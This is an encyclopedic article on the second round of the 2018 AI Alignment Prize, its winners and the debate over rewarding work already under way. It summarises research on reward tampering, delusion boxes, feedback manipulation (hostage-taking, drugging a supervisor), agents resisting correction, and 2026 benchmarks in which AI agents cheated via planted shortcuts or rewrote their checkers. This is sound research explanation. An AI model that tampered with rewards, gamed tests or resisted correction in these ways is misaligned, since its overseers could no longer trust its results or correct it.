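# The second round of the AI Alignment Prize (April 2018): the winning entries and what became of them

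## The prize, the April 2018 announcement and the dispute over whom to reward

The AI Alignment Prize was a small contest that ran on the internet forum LessWrong from November 2017 to January 2019. It paid for publicly posted ideas on how to make a smarter-than-human AI share human goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, organised it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, funded it. The second of its four rounds ended in April 2018 with five awards totalling $15,000. A reader's complaint about the top award started a short argument over what a research prize is for.

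### Terms and setting

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Researchers often approach it through reinforcement learning, training or designing an agent to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. A reward function assigns a reward to each situation or action, and a policy determines which action the agent takes in each situation. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a reward function that gives it a point for every gram of dust it picks up. One policy is to drive towards the nearest dust. Another is to keep emptying the bag onto the carpet and picking the dust up again, which earns more points over a long afternoon.

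A utility function scores whole outcomes by how good they are, and the owner's would give a low score to an afternoon of dumping and re-collecting dust. Shah (2018), in issue 3 of *The Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of the field, traced misalignment to this gap between the reward function people write down and the utility function they want. He was summarising a paper that compares alignment with the economics of incomplete contracts, since nobody can write a contract or a reward function that covers every situation.

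In 2018, LessWrong was a discussion forum for people interested in human reasoning, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. A new team had recently rebuilt it. Readers voted posts up or down, giving each a running score called karma, and moderators featured, or "curated", a few. A good deal of alignment research appeared there as blog posts and was never published in a journal, so a contest for blog posts made sense.

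### The rules

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for the first round. Entries could be any length, but they had to contain novel ideas about alignment and first appear online within the round's dates. The organisers wanted technical, philosophical and strategic work on future systems smarter than humans, not general AI research or work on the dangers of the machine learning systems of the day. Groups could enter. Someone asked whether a paper showing that alignment might be a smaller problem than people thought could qualify, and was told that it could. The organisers said that the judging would be subjective, that Christiano would make the final decision, and that no organisation backed the prize.

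Early on, a reader who did alignment research for a living asked whether they should stay out of the contest to leave room for newcomers. The organisers replied that they certainly did not want to exclude experts, and asked the reader to submit.

The first round drew over 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) tripled the prize money to $15,000, divided it among six winners, and promised at least $10,000 for a second round under the same rules. One reader of the results said it had never occurred to them that a blog post might count as an entry. By the middle of March 2018, entries were arriving more slowly than in the first round.

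### The announcement of April 2018

The results of the second round appeared at 03:08 UTC on 16 April 2018, according to the timestamp on LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* page. In the United States it was still the evening of 15 April, the date by which the organisers had promised to award the prizes. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported that they had received 37 entries and had again paid more than planned, $15,000 instead of $10,000.

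| Award | Winner and affiliation | Entry | Judges' comment, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, $5,000 | Tom Everitt (Australian National University and DeepMind) and Marcus Hutter (Australian National University) | *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* | A detailed and rigorous account of possible sources of misalignment, tying together much earlier work |
| Second, $4,000 | Scott Garrabrant (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) | Four posts: *Knowledge is Freedom*, *Robustness to Scale*, *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* and *Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI* | Each a small but noticeable step forward, adding up to a sizeable contribution |
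| Third, $3,000 | Stuart Armstrong (Future of Humanity Institute, FHI) | *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, and other posts from the round | Human values can be under-defined in many ways; productive at teasing these out and suggesting workarounds |
| Fourth, $2,000 | Vanessa Kosoy (MIRI) | *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* | A rigorous treatment of an idea that might soften the drawbacks of extreme optimisation |
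| Fifth, $1,000 | Alex Zhu (unaffiliated) | Several LessWrong posts | Good framings of several alignment problems, and a surprising amount of good discussion |

The entries are very different. Everitt and Hutter wrote a long survey of how a reinforcement learner's goals can go wrong. Kosoy proved results about quantilization, which is choosing at random among the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the single best one. Armstrong and Zhu wrote about what it would mean to get human values right.

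Garrabrant could not decide which of his four posts to enter. He listed them from most to least forum karma and remarked that his own ranking was the reverse. He offered several guesses as to why, including noise, and left the choice to the judges, who took all four as a single entry.

### The dispute

A reader commenting on the announcement asked why the prize should reward a 67-page paper that was already in the works and happened to come out during the contest, if the goal was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened.

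At the launch, the organisers had said they wanted to encourage "more and better work". The natural measure of "more" is counterfactual impact, meaning the difference a prize makes to what people do. By that measure, the $5,000 for Everitt and Hutter looks wasted.

The funder replied that he had a different aim: in the long run, he wanted a world where good alignment work reliably attracts money and the people who do it have plenty. Refusing to pay for work already under way would save money only in the sense that he would keep it instead of an alignment researcher getting it. He also expected bad incentives, even if the judges turned away only the obvious cases. Every winner would need a story in which the prize had plausibly made the difference, and then nobody could tell how much difference it really made. He already wished there were less unspoken pressure of this kind.

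In the thread under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's launch post, one entrant thanked the organisers for getting them to write up something they had been putting off. The entrant also linked to an older version so that the judges could discount any work done before November. If the judges penalised entrants for providing such links, people would soon stop including them.

Other readers agreed with the funder for different reasons. One compared the problem with learning calibration, the skill of being right 70% of the time when one claims 70% confidence. This reader argued that people should train calibration by aiming for a good overall accuracy score and treating poor calibration as one more way to improve it, and that a prize should likewise reward output and let additional output follow. Another thought the contest existed to lend prestige to useful work, so it did not matter whether the money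 had motivated the winners, as long as people trusted the judges to choose by usefulness. A third held that an ideal prize would select for both quality and additional output, and that it was worth spending an hour or two looking for a way to do this, but that anyone who did not find one should simply reward quality.

The objector conceded that it is hard to select for additional work without odd side effects, but maintained that this case was nowhere near the fuzzy boundary. One of the organisers then asked for a wording that would define the boundary. The objector did not want one, arguing that people would try to game explicit rules, so a prize should have only the rules that logistics require and leave the rest to the judges' discretion.

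The funder seems to have been right about the choice of winners. Entrants learn from results as well as rules, and if the judges had visibly passed over a strong paper for being too far along, the next professional with a strong paper would have known to be vague about when the work began. But his argument does not address whether the contest was worth running, and counterfactual impact matters for that question. Judges can try to estimate it afterwards without asking the winners to prove it.

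Shah noted a week later that his newsletter had already covered all the winning work except Everitt and Hutter's long paper. For that audience, at least, theirs was the entry that most needed pointing out, though nobody in the thread made this argument for the award. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money and asked for criticism. The award also brought the paper a reader who worked through it and posted notes section by section, from a possible typo in a footnote to doubts about whether its proposals for better training data would help in situations no human had ever described. Everitt promised a revised draft.

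### What the prize caused

The best evidence in the prize's favour comes from Garrabrant, who had won the first round with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that sorts the ways optimising a stand-in for a goal can fail to achieve the goal. In a comment on the first-round results from Mowshowitz and colleagues, he wrote that the post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He added that writing it had started him writing in public, and he credited it with the posts he had published since, which include the four that won second prize in April. If he is right about his own motives, the first-round prize led to a good part of the second round's winning work.

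Kosoy said something similar when the contest closed in January 2019. Her essay on what she calls the learning-theoretic research agenda had won the third round, and she thought that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem, but the contest seemed to her a suitable occasion for an essay. Looking back, she thought the time was well spent regardless of the prize.

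Both statements are believable and fairly modest, though Garrabrant and Kosoy were winners speaking in public to the people who had paid them. They already worked on alignment, so the prize did not bring them to the subject. It did affect what they wrote up and when, which is worth something in a field where ideas sit unpublished.

People who had not won were less impressed. One wrote in January 2019 that submitting anything had come to seem pointless, because the winners would mostly be people of a certain standing who would have done their work anyway. Another had thought about writing more to compete but did nothing extra. A third looked through the list of awards and found no winner whose full-time project was outside alignment.

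Alex Turner, who had won second prize in the third round, corrected this last claim. He had been doing coursework and research on computational molecule design at the time. He had worked out his winning idea, a way of limiting an AI's side effects by listing the changes it may make, in his spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week. He later shared first place in the fourth round, and CHAI (2019), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, announced the result as a former intern's success. Of the contest's entrants, Turner came closest to being a discovered amateur, but he said he first developed the idea for his application to CHAI, so the prize deserves only part of the credit.

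### Amateurs

Four of the five awards in April 2018 went to people at research institutions. MIRI's newsletter listed one winner, Garrabrant, as a research fellow and two others, Armstrong and Kosoy, as associates. Unaffiliated entrants won $1,000 of the $15,000 in prize money. In the first round, two unaffiliated entrants, John Maxwell and Alex Mennen, had won $4,000 of the same total.

These figures cannot show how amateurs fared relative to their numbers, because the organisers never published a full list of entries. A reader asked for one after the first round, and the reply was that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners.

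Amateurs did get something from the contest besides money. The organisers emailed comments to many entrants, including some who lost. One first-round entrant revived a blog after four years of silence to take part, and another said the competition had prompted them to work out an idea they had had for months. A self-described random amateur reader reported putting real effort into alignment for the first time, and guessed that the cause was the impression that serious researchers wanted to hear from people like them, rather than the money or the feedback.

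That impression was hard to keep up once the results came in. One participant recalled finding the winning entries around the second round more polished than anything they could hope to produce, and suspecting that other newcomers had felt the same and left. By January 2019 another commenter had concluded that a prize for the best work is a poor way to bring people into a field, because beginners need small and gradual rewards. The organisers had deliberately opened the contest to everyone and judged entries on quality alone, and a contest run that way will mostly pay professionals.

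### The third round and the end

The April announcement also opened a third round, with the same minimums of $10,000 in total and $5,000 for first place. It covered work posted between 1 January and 30 June 2018, so that people could enter pieces they had published during the second round but not submitted. Several people, including Turner, submitted their entries in the comments under the announcement.

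In July, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported entries from only 12 participants. They gave $7,500 to Kosoy and $2,500 to Turner. They suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they let the fourth round run to the end of the year. They also asked each participant for a single entry instead of a list. Ten entries came in, but the judges paid out $20,000, twice the minimum: $7,500 to Turner, $7,500 to Garrabrant and his co-author Abram Demski for their sequence *Embedded Agency*, and $2,500 each to Ryan Carey and Wei Dai. The organisers announced these results on 20 January 2019 and ended the contest in the same post. They wrote that participation had been slowing from round to round and that the contest was not worth continuing in its current form.

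The LessWrong summary lists 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries for the four rounds. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the third counts participants and the fourth round allowed only one entry per participant. The same page mistakenly gives the total paid as $50,000. The amounts it lists for the four rounds are $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000, which match the organisers' announcements and add up to $60,000.

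In the discussion that followed, Slepnev explained that he had suggested ending the contest and the others had agreed. He thought the first two rounds had succeeded because the contest was new, and that nobody does good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. In his view, offering ten times as much might have brought in more entries, but mostly bad ones. The prize lacked prestige, which is hard to gain without already having some. He also said that it is no fun to work on a project that isn't growing. Running the contest also took up the organisers' time.

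Not everyone accepted this. One commenter pointed out that a shrinking field improves each entrant's odds, so the number of entries ought to settle somewhere above zero, and that the organisers could always cancel a round in which nothing deserved a prize. Another thought a year was too short a trial, because good researchers might take that long to believe that the money would keep coming, and then need months more to produce something. The totals for the last two rounds, 12 and 10 entries, fit the first commenter's argument, but the fourth round was open for more than twice as long as the third, so the rate of entries had fallen by more than half. Judging by the prizes they awarded, the judges thought the quality of the best work had, if anything, gone up. Slepnev was looking at the number of entrants, but someone who cared mainly about the best few pieces could have continued the prize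 on the same record.

Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the contest within a month and invited people to pester him if he didn't, which they did. A reader later went through everything he had posted since January and found no such piece. The six posts about the contest collected on LessWrong by September 2022 don't include one either.

Later prizes have been larger and in some cases much more specific. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had since founded, invited proposals on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look just as good to the people checking it. The center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The total was more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize spent across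 all its rounds. More than a quarter of the proposals received money, compared with five of 37 entries in April 2018.

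## First prize: Everitt and Hutter on how a reinforcement learner's goals go wrong

Everitt and Hutter kept working on their first-prize paper after the award, and the current version, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, is dated 22 June 2018. They start from a standard mathematical model of a learning agent, place the agent inside the world it acts on, and look for every point where its reward can differ from what its designers want. The paper proposes a fix for most of the failures it lists.

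### The agent and its formulas

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It never directly sees the underlying state of the world, sₜ. One observation may reveal little about the state, so the agent bases each action on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. Its policy π gives the probability of each next action after each possible history.

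The agent does not know its true environment, μ. It has a collection M of hypotheses about it, and gives each hypothesis ν a weight ξ(ν). The probability it assigns to any event X is the weighted average

ξ(X) = Σ ξ(ν) · ν(X),

where the sum runs over every ν in M, and ν(X) is the probability of X if ν is true. As the history grows, hypotheses that predicted it well gain weight. The agent's utility for a history is

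u = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then picks the policy with the highest value

V(π) = E[u | do(π)].

Here E is the average over possible histories, weighted by ξ, and do(π) means that the agent's actions follow π.

No practical system reasons this well. Everitt and Hutter defend the idealisation by arguing that any intelligent agent has an incentive to get closer to it, so the model may show where capable systems are heading.

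To define misalignment, they compare u with the designer's own utility function, call it h. The designer cares about states of the world, which the agent cannot see, so h stands for the designer's expected utility given the history the agent has seen. The agent's misalignment is the average of |h − u| over the histories that its starting policy produces in the true environment. They rescale both functions to have mean 0 and mean square 1, so that the choice of units makes no difference. A short proof then gives

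true value ≥ agent's own score − misalignment,

where the true value is the average of h and the agent's own score is the average of u. Two averages can never differ by more than the average gap between the things averaged. The inequality runs in one direction only: a weak agent can be badly misaligned and still do useful work, as most AI systems did in 2018.

### Misspecified rewards and reward tampering

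Everitt and Hutter search for failures systematically by drawing the agent and its world as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. For each item in the graph, they ask whether it could be wrong or misleading from the start, and whether the agent's actions could alter it.

In the familiar case, the programmers write down the wrong reward function from the start, and no hacking is involved. In the video game *CoastRunners* the player is supposed to win a boat race, but an agent trained on the game's points went round in a small circle, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats. Another agent, playing *Road Runner*, let itself be killed at the end of the first level because the second was harder.

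The two found no cure for this as long as the reward function stays fixed after launch. Their remedy is a reward predictor, a component that keeps learning from human feedback while the agent runs, and supplies the reward. When the agent finds a strategy that scores well and that people dislike, they can object, and the predictor adjusts. This assumes that the feedback keeps arriving intact and that the predictor is flexible enough to represent what people want. (Quantilization, the subject of Kosoy's entry, limits the damage from a wrong reward function without correcting it.)

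Reward tampering is a different failure. In one of the paper's scenarios, an automated system administrator notices that a variable in the computer's memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it. This is ideal behaviour for an agent that maximises u. Because u depends only on the rewards, any history in which every reward equals 1 is optimal, however the agent got those rewards. A reward function that punishes tampering doesn't help, because an agent able to replace the function will get its reward from the replacement.

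The proposed remedy changes what the agent adds up. Instead of predicting its future rewards, the agent predicts future actions and observations and scores them with the reward function it has now, Rₜ:

u′ = γRₜ(a₁o₁) + γ²Rₜ(a₁o₁a₂o₂) + …

This sum does not include later versions of the reward function, so the agent gains nothing by altering them. Everitt and Hutter call this method simulation optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. It requires an agent with an explicit model of the world, separate from its reward. It also takes the present reward function as given, including any mistakes in it.

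Everitt and Hutter's follow-up, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), has an example small enough to check by hand. An agent gathers objects for a user, and an expert has correctly told it that the user wants diamonds. The agent then acts twice. Each time, it can look for a diamond (which succeeds a quarter of the time), pick up a rock (which always succeeds), or consult a fool (who always says that the user wants rocks). It earns a reward of 1 whenever the object it has just gathered matches the latest feedback.

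| Plan | Value to a reward maximiser | Value to an agent that judges by its present feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a diamond twice | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Consult the fool, then take a rock | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The reward maximiser goes to the fool. The other agent still counts only diamonds when it considers a future in which it holds the rock, so it keeps looking for diamonds. Having more time makes the fool more attractive to the reward maximiser. With ten actions, honest search is worth 2.5 to it and the fool is worth 9, so diamonds would have to turn up more than nine times in ten for honest search to be the better choice.

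The remaining choice is whether the agent should plan for changes to its own goals. If it expects its future self to follow whatever reward function is then in place, it has reason to protect its current one from both hackers and its own programmers. An agent that plans as if its current policy would run forever does not resist correction. But it won't guard against hackers either, and it may build helper programs that keep pursuing the old goal after programmers correct the agent.

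### Delusion boxes and corrupted feedback

An agent can also leave its reward function alone and feed it false observations. A surveillance system rewarded for low crime might short-circuit its cameras so that it observes no crime. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau called the extreme case a delusion box, in which the agent controls everything it observes. Having the agent judge future outcomes by its present reward function offers little protection, because the function's only input is the camera feed.

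Everitt and Hutter offer two partial remedies. The first is to restrict the agent's search to policies that use its original sensors and actions, so that it does not plan around a second, secret set. Their idealised agent meets this restriction by definition, but they leave open how to guarantee it in a real one. The second is again the reward predictor. People outside the box can see that nothing useful is happening and report it, after which the agent must do some work or find a new trick. This helps only if the agent controls its observations but not the feedback, and if the predictor learns faster than the agent invents tricks.

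That gives the agent a reason to manipulate the feedback. In another scenario, a city's AI learns residents' wishes through a web form, discovers that it can submit the form as often as it likes, and uses it to approve everything it does. The paper also describes a household robot that takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls below the maximum.

If an agent gains from misleading the predictor, it has what the paper calls a direct incentive to corrupt feedback. Four designs remove that incentive, and they differ in which feedback the agent uses to score an imagined future.

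| Design | Feedback that scores the imagined future | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Only what has arrived so far | The agent does not foresee correction, so it may carry out a theft that it knows people will condemn |
| Integrated Bayesian | What the agent expects to receive, with agent and predictor as a single reasoner | Often too much computation |
| Corruption test | What the agent expects to receive, but only under plans that leave the predictor's expected future beliefs equal to its present ones | Sometimes no plan passes |
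| Counterfactual | What would have arrived had the agent followed a fixed default policy | Everything depends on the choice of default |

The integrated design works because a Bayesian agent cannot plan to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Evidence it already expects with certainty doesn't change those beliefs.

Even with these designs, an agent can end up corrupting its feedback for some other reason, and the corrupted feedback may then encourage it to continue. The defence against this is decoupled data, which is feedback about situations other than the one the agent is in. Suppose an agent has given its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything. The supervisor's rating of the current situation is now worthless, and the predictor cannot detect the problem from the rating alone, because a drugged supervisor gives the same number that a good situation would earn.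 But if the predictor has also learned from stories about drugged supervisors, written by sober people, it can check the rating against those stories.

Everitt and Hutter cite a theorem from their earlier work with colleagues that a learner can infer the true utility function from sufficiently rich decoupled data, even when some of the data is corrupt. They leave open how rich the data must be and how to measure that richness. They also concede that one can always imagine a more drastic action that overwrites enough of the stored feedback to appear good.

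### Distributional shift and a reader's objections

Distributional shift means that an agent meets situations unlike those it learned from. The June abstract lists it beside wireheading and delusion boxes, but the paper has no section on it. The closest example is a reward predictor that has learned from books that happiness is good but cannot tell a real smile from a fake one. The agent persuades its supervisor to have a smile painted on. The paper's tools provide only more feedback here, where possible about situations that have not yet occurred. For this to work, somebody has to think of the painted smile in advance, or the predictor has to generalise as people would.

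The reader who posted notes under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement disputed this assumption. The reader wrote that decoupled data is nice, but the underlying issue is induction, or how to predict reward in new situations. An agent could learn everything about human preferences over normal states of the world, hear stories about some unusual ones, and still be misaligned in states that no human ever mentioned.

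The objection is right. Two reward functions can agree on every rated case and disagree everywhere else, and no amount of honest data about the rated cases can distinguish them. The theorem about decoupled data avoids this problem only if "sufficiently rich" means covering every situation that matters, in which case there are no new situations left to worry about.

The June revision does not answer it. A sentence in the section on decoupled data breaks off after "There are still ways in which decoupled data can fail to", and another after "Just because it can be correctly". One paragraph appears repeatedly, evidently by accident.

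The revision does better on smaller points. The June text corrects what the reader had suspected was a typo in a footnote, and a puzzling remark about which symbol stood for the agent's prior no longer applies. The reader had also complained that two utility functions favouring the same policy could count as misaligned just because one varies more than the other. Rescaling both functions seems to fix this, but Everitt and Hutter do not specify which policy they average over when they rescale. If it is the agent's own policy, its true value and its own score are both zero by construction, which makes the inequality uninformative. If it is some other policy, the two functions can still vary by different amounts under the agent's own.

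Two other objections remain. The reader doubted that restricting an agent to its original sensors would stop it from building new ones, since it could use its original actions to build them and then encode useful facts inside its high-reward delusions. The reader also worried about the default policy in the counterfactual design. If the default is to do nothing, the agent will predict programmers who are confused and trying to repair it, and will learn from that behaviour. The June text recommends choosing the default well, perhaps one that explores at random or seeks knowledge. Such a default may produce more varied feedback, but it doesn't address how people react to a machine that behaves oddly.

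Finally, the reader hesitated to call any of the designs aligned, because an agent can learn a value function from people, maximise it faithfully, and still have learned the wrong one. The paper changed a little on this point. The abstract of a public draft dated 27 April, Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* (2018), promised "a number of aligned AI designs". By June the abstract offered "high-level blueprints", and the title had changed to "Bayesian History-Based".

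### The 2019 paper and Shah's verdict

The June version now carries a note that the 2019 paper supersedes it. In that paper, Everitt and Hutter distinguish reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in how the objective is written, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that produces the reward. They then consider only tampering, whether with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its inputs. They acknowledge that an agent with no reason to tamper may still have a bad reward function. The reader's question about induction is therefore outside the new paper's scope.

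Most of the remedies carried over under new names. Simulation optimisation, for example, became current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The method changed more. The new diagrams mark which items are the agent's decisions and which are the rewards it maximises. If a path of arrows leads from a decision through some item to a reward, the agent may have an incentive to tamper with that item. The exception is an item that leads to the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, because it matters to the agent only as information. A remedy changes the design to remove the path, and checking for a path is easier than checking a separate proof for every design.

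The paper's running example also shows why it matters whether an agent plans for changes to its reward function. The agent starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks, and visiting the user would correct it to reward diamonds instead. A plain reward maximiser changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores future changes to it has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

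To deal with false observations, Everitt and Hutter adopt Bill Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw camera image. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its lens can still correctly believe that there is no diamond. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs accurately, which is difficult with a neural network.

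In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called the 2018 paper a great organisation and explanation of several older papers and wished he had read it sooner. He thought the integrated Bayesian agent was the clear winner, and that its only downside was the amount of computation it needs. That seems too generous. The designer has to specify how human feedback relates to human preferences, and the agent cannot learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward. In a later revision of the 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter warn that if the designer gets that relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

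Shah worried that the guarantees depend on how one models the situation. If he wakes up refreshed and thinks better, one could say that something has corrupted his policy, or that he has a fixed policy that takes tiredness as an input. The revised 2019 paper accepts a version of this point. Whether an action counts as tampering with the reward function depends on which part of the environment one labels the reward function and on what one intended the agent to do.

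### Gaming and tampering by language models

Most of the examples in the 2018 paper were hypothetical, as Everitt and Hutter said. By 2026 researchers could count real ones. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents hard assignments in ten categories, from protein design to chess, and in most of them planted a clue that led to a forbidden shortcut, such as a reference answer. Trying to use the shortcut counted as cheating, but just noticing the clue did not. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. Even Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research, where the shortcut was an archive with a claimed proof. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and opened the file in its next step.

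In the paper's terms this is mostly a misspecified reward. The agents generally exploited the fact that the scoring system ignores where an answer came from, rather than tampering with the system itself. The percentages cover only opportunities to cheat that Phan and colleagues planted, and they caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take those opportunities. They also found that an explicit reminder to work honestly can reduce cheating substantially. But in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a similar test on machine-learning tasks, judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

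There is less evidence of tampering itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes arithmetic puzzles in which a model can rewrite the function that checks its answer, which is corruption of the reward function in the strict sense. In one experiment, the researchers disclosed this loophole in the training prompts for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and the models exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the hint at test time, the behaviour almost disappeared. The hint came close to permission, so the result shows how readily reward training produces tampering once a model knows how, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would tamper against instructions.

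Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested false observations directly in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They had four language models play text versions of small grid games from 2017, without telling them the goal. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In the tomato-watering game, one tile makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in visible reward and 3.41 in hidden score over 100 episodes. The tile is a small delusion box, but a model that stayed on it would have earned a visible reward of about 55, so GPT-5-mini probably moved on and off it. The same model repeated the *CoastRunners* failure in a boat-race game, stepping on and off one rewarded tile instead of going round the course. It also did badly in the game meant to test distributional shift, but that was a spatial reasoning error about where the lava was, so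 it isn't evidence about the model's goals.

The 2018 remedy for tampering is hard to apply to systems like these. It needs an agent that imagines futures and then scores them separately, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to get that from a learner without an explicit model of the world. Reinforcement learning on language models usually just makes rewarded outputs more likely. Developers can still isolate the grader from the model, but in 2019 Everitt and Hutter did not expect isolation to hold indefinitely as agents became more capable.

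## Second and fourth prizes: Garrabrant and Kosoy on safety under stronger optimisation

Many safety measures, including isolating the grader, may fail as agents become more capable. Garrabrant's most popular entry gave people terms for describing this weakness. Kosoy worked on quantilization, a design whose guarantee holds however good the agent becomes at optimising.

### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) argued that a proposal for a safe AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capabilities change.

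A design is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant checks this by imagining that the system really did maximise whatever it is optimising for. Suppose an online shop rewards its AI only for sales, but has blocked every way of selling it could think of except giving honest advice. A more capable system finds a way the shop missed and stops giving honest advice.

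A design is robust to scaling down if its safety does not depend on the system being powerful enough. No design works at every level of weakness, so the aim is to fail gracefully. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. It behaves well if its predictions are perfect, but errors compound, especially if the design stacks many predictions of people on top of one another. If each of ten predictions is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The system may then optimise for something close to a random goal.

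Robustness to relative scale means safety does not depend on the system's parts being about equally capable. Garrabrant imagines one part that suggests plans and another that checks them for problems. If the suggester improves faster, it may find plans with problems the checker can't detect. Everitt and Hutter's reward predictor has this weakness, since it protects people only if it learns faster than the agent invents tricks.

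Garrabrant wrote that he wanted to communicate the concept of robustness to scale, not to persuade. He accepted that people might have to build a system that lacks it, but said they should at least realise they are doing it. He was very worried by proposals that weren't robust to scale, because he expected capabilities to rise far and quickly.

In the comments on *Robustness to Scale*, one reader was less concerned about scaling down, because developers can measure whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. The reader also thought relative scale was manageable for a scheme that needs only the modest assumption that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. Another reader replied that in a game with unequal roles, training might improve one side faster than the other, and the first agreed that these were the interesting cases. Garrabrant's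 example has unequal roles, suggesting plans and checking them, so the exchange doesn't resolve the concern it raises.

The vocabulary caught on. Vaniver, a LessWrong user who nominated the post for the forum's review of 2018, called the concept a primary explanation of why MIRI's style of research is useful. Vaniver already knew the concept, though, and couldn't say whether anyone had learned it from the post. Later posts that link to *Robustness to Scale* include Turner's prize-winning one on whitelisting and a 2022 piece on how an AI might defeat interpretability tools. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, opens with its writer admitting to having only recently seen the value of that part of the idea.

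### Garrabrant's other three posts

*Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* discusses what researchers can learn from proxies, since nobody has a superintelligent AI to experiment on. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Garrabrant names four proxies: current machine learning systems, individual humans, groups (in which he includes evolution), and abstract mathematical models. He wants people to use all of them and to know where each one fails. Machine learning allows quick experiments, but the systems of 2018 were not very smart, and a safety method might work on them only because they lacked some ability. That drawback is much smaller now. One reader would distrust any conclusion from abstract models that the other proxies didn't confirm. Garrabrant answered that abstract models mostly give upper bounds on capability and the others lower bounds,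 so a disagreement between them calls for wide error bars.

*Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* is about a question people often ask: by what date is there a 50% chance of AGI, given that civilisation doesn't collapse first? In Garrabrant's example, Alice thinks that AGI, if nothing prevented it, would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She thinks the same of a nuclear war that would end civilisation, and whichever comes first prevents the other. Ignoring war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. Given that war does not come first, the median is much sooner, because war would probably have prevented a late AGI. Garrabrant puts this median at 33 years, which is actually the mean, though the error doesn't affect his point. If t is a fraction of the century, the chance that AGI has arrived by t, given that it comes before war, is 2t − t², which reaches one half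 after about 29 years.

His replacement is to sample a possible future and, if it ends in war, sample another in which nothing decisive has happened by the date of the war, repeating this until a future reaches AGI. A reader observed that this restores Alice's 50 years, but found it unclear what the procedure measures if AGI and war share causes, such as the speed of technological progress. The reader thought it would be simpler to ask what Alice would predict with the other dangers removed from her model.

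*Knowledge is Freedom*, the post Garrabrant himself rated highest, defines knowledge by what an agent is able to do. Suppose an agent can press a red button whatever the colour of the sky, and can likewise press a green one. It knows whether the sky is blue if it can also follow the policy "red if the sky is blue, green if not". More generally, an agent knows a fact if, whenever it could follow each of several policies, it could also choose between them based on that fact. By this definition, an agent with a real choice cannot know its own action, since it cannot follow the policy "do B if I do A, and A if I don't". Garrabrant noted the odd consequence that an agent with only one available action knows everything. He also admitted to being confused about the word "could", which the definition depends on.

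In Mowshowitz and colleagues' thread, Garrabrant guessed at why the votes ran opposite to his own ranking. One guess was that important insights take more background to follow. Another was that old ideas are better because they have survived, but excite him less because he already knows them. A reader gave a simpler explanation for the one post they hadn't voted for, *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*. It tells people which question to ask, and the reader wasn't convinced. *Robustness to Scale* is easier to endorse because it only "stakes out conceptual ground".

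That explains one low score, but not that of *Knowledge is Freedom*, which the same reader had voted for. The readers picked the post that other people would find most useful, while Garrabrant's favourite mattered more to his own research.

### Quantilization and its bound

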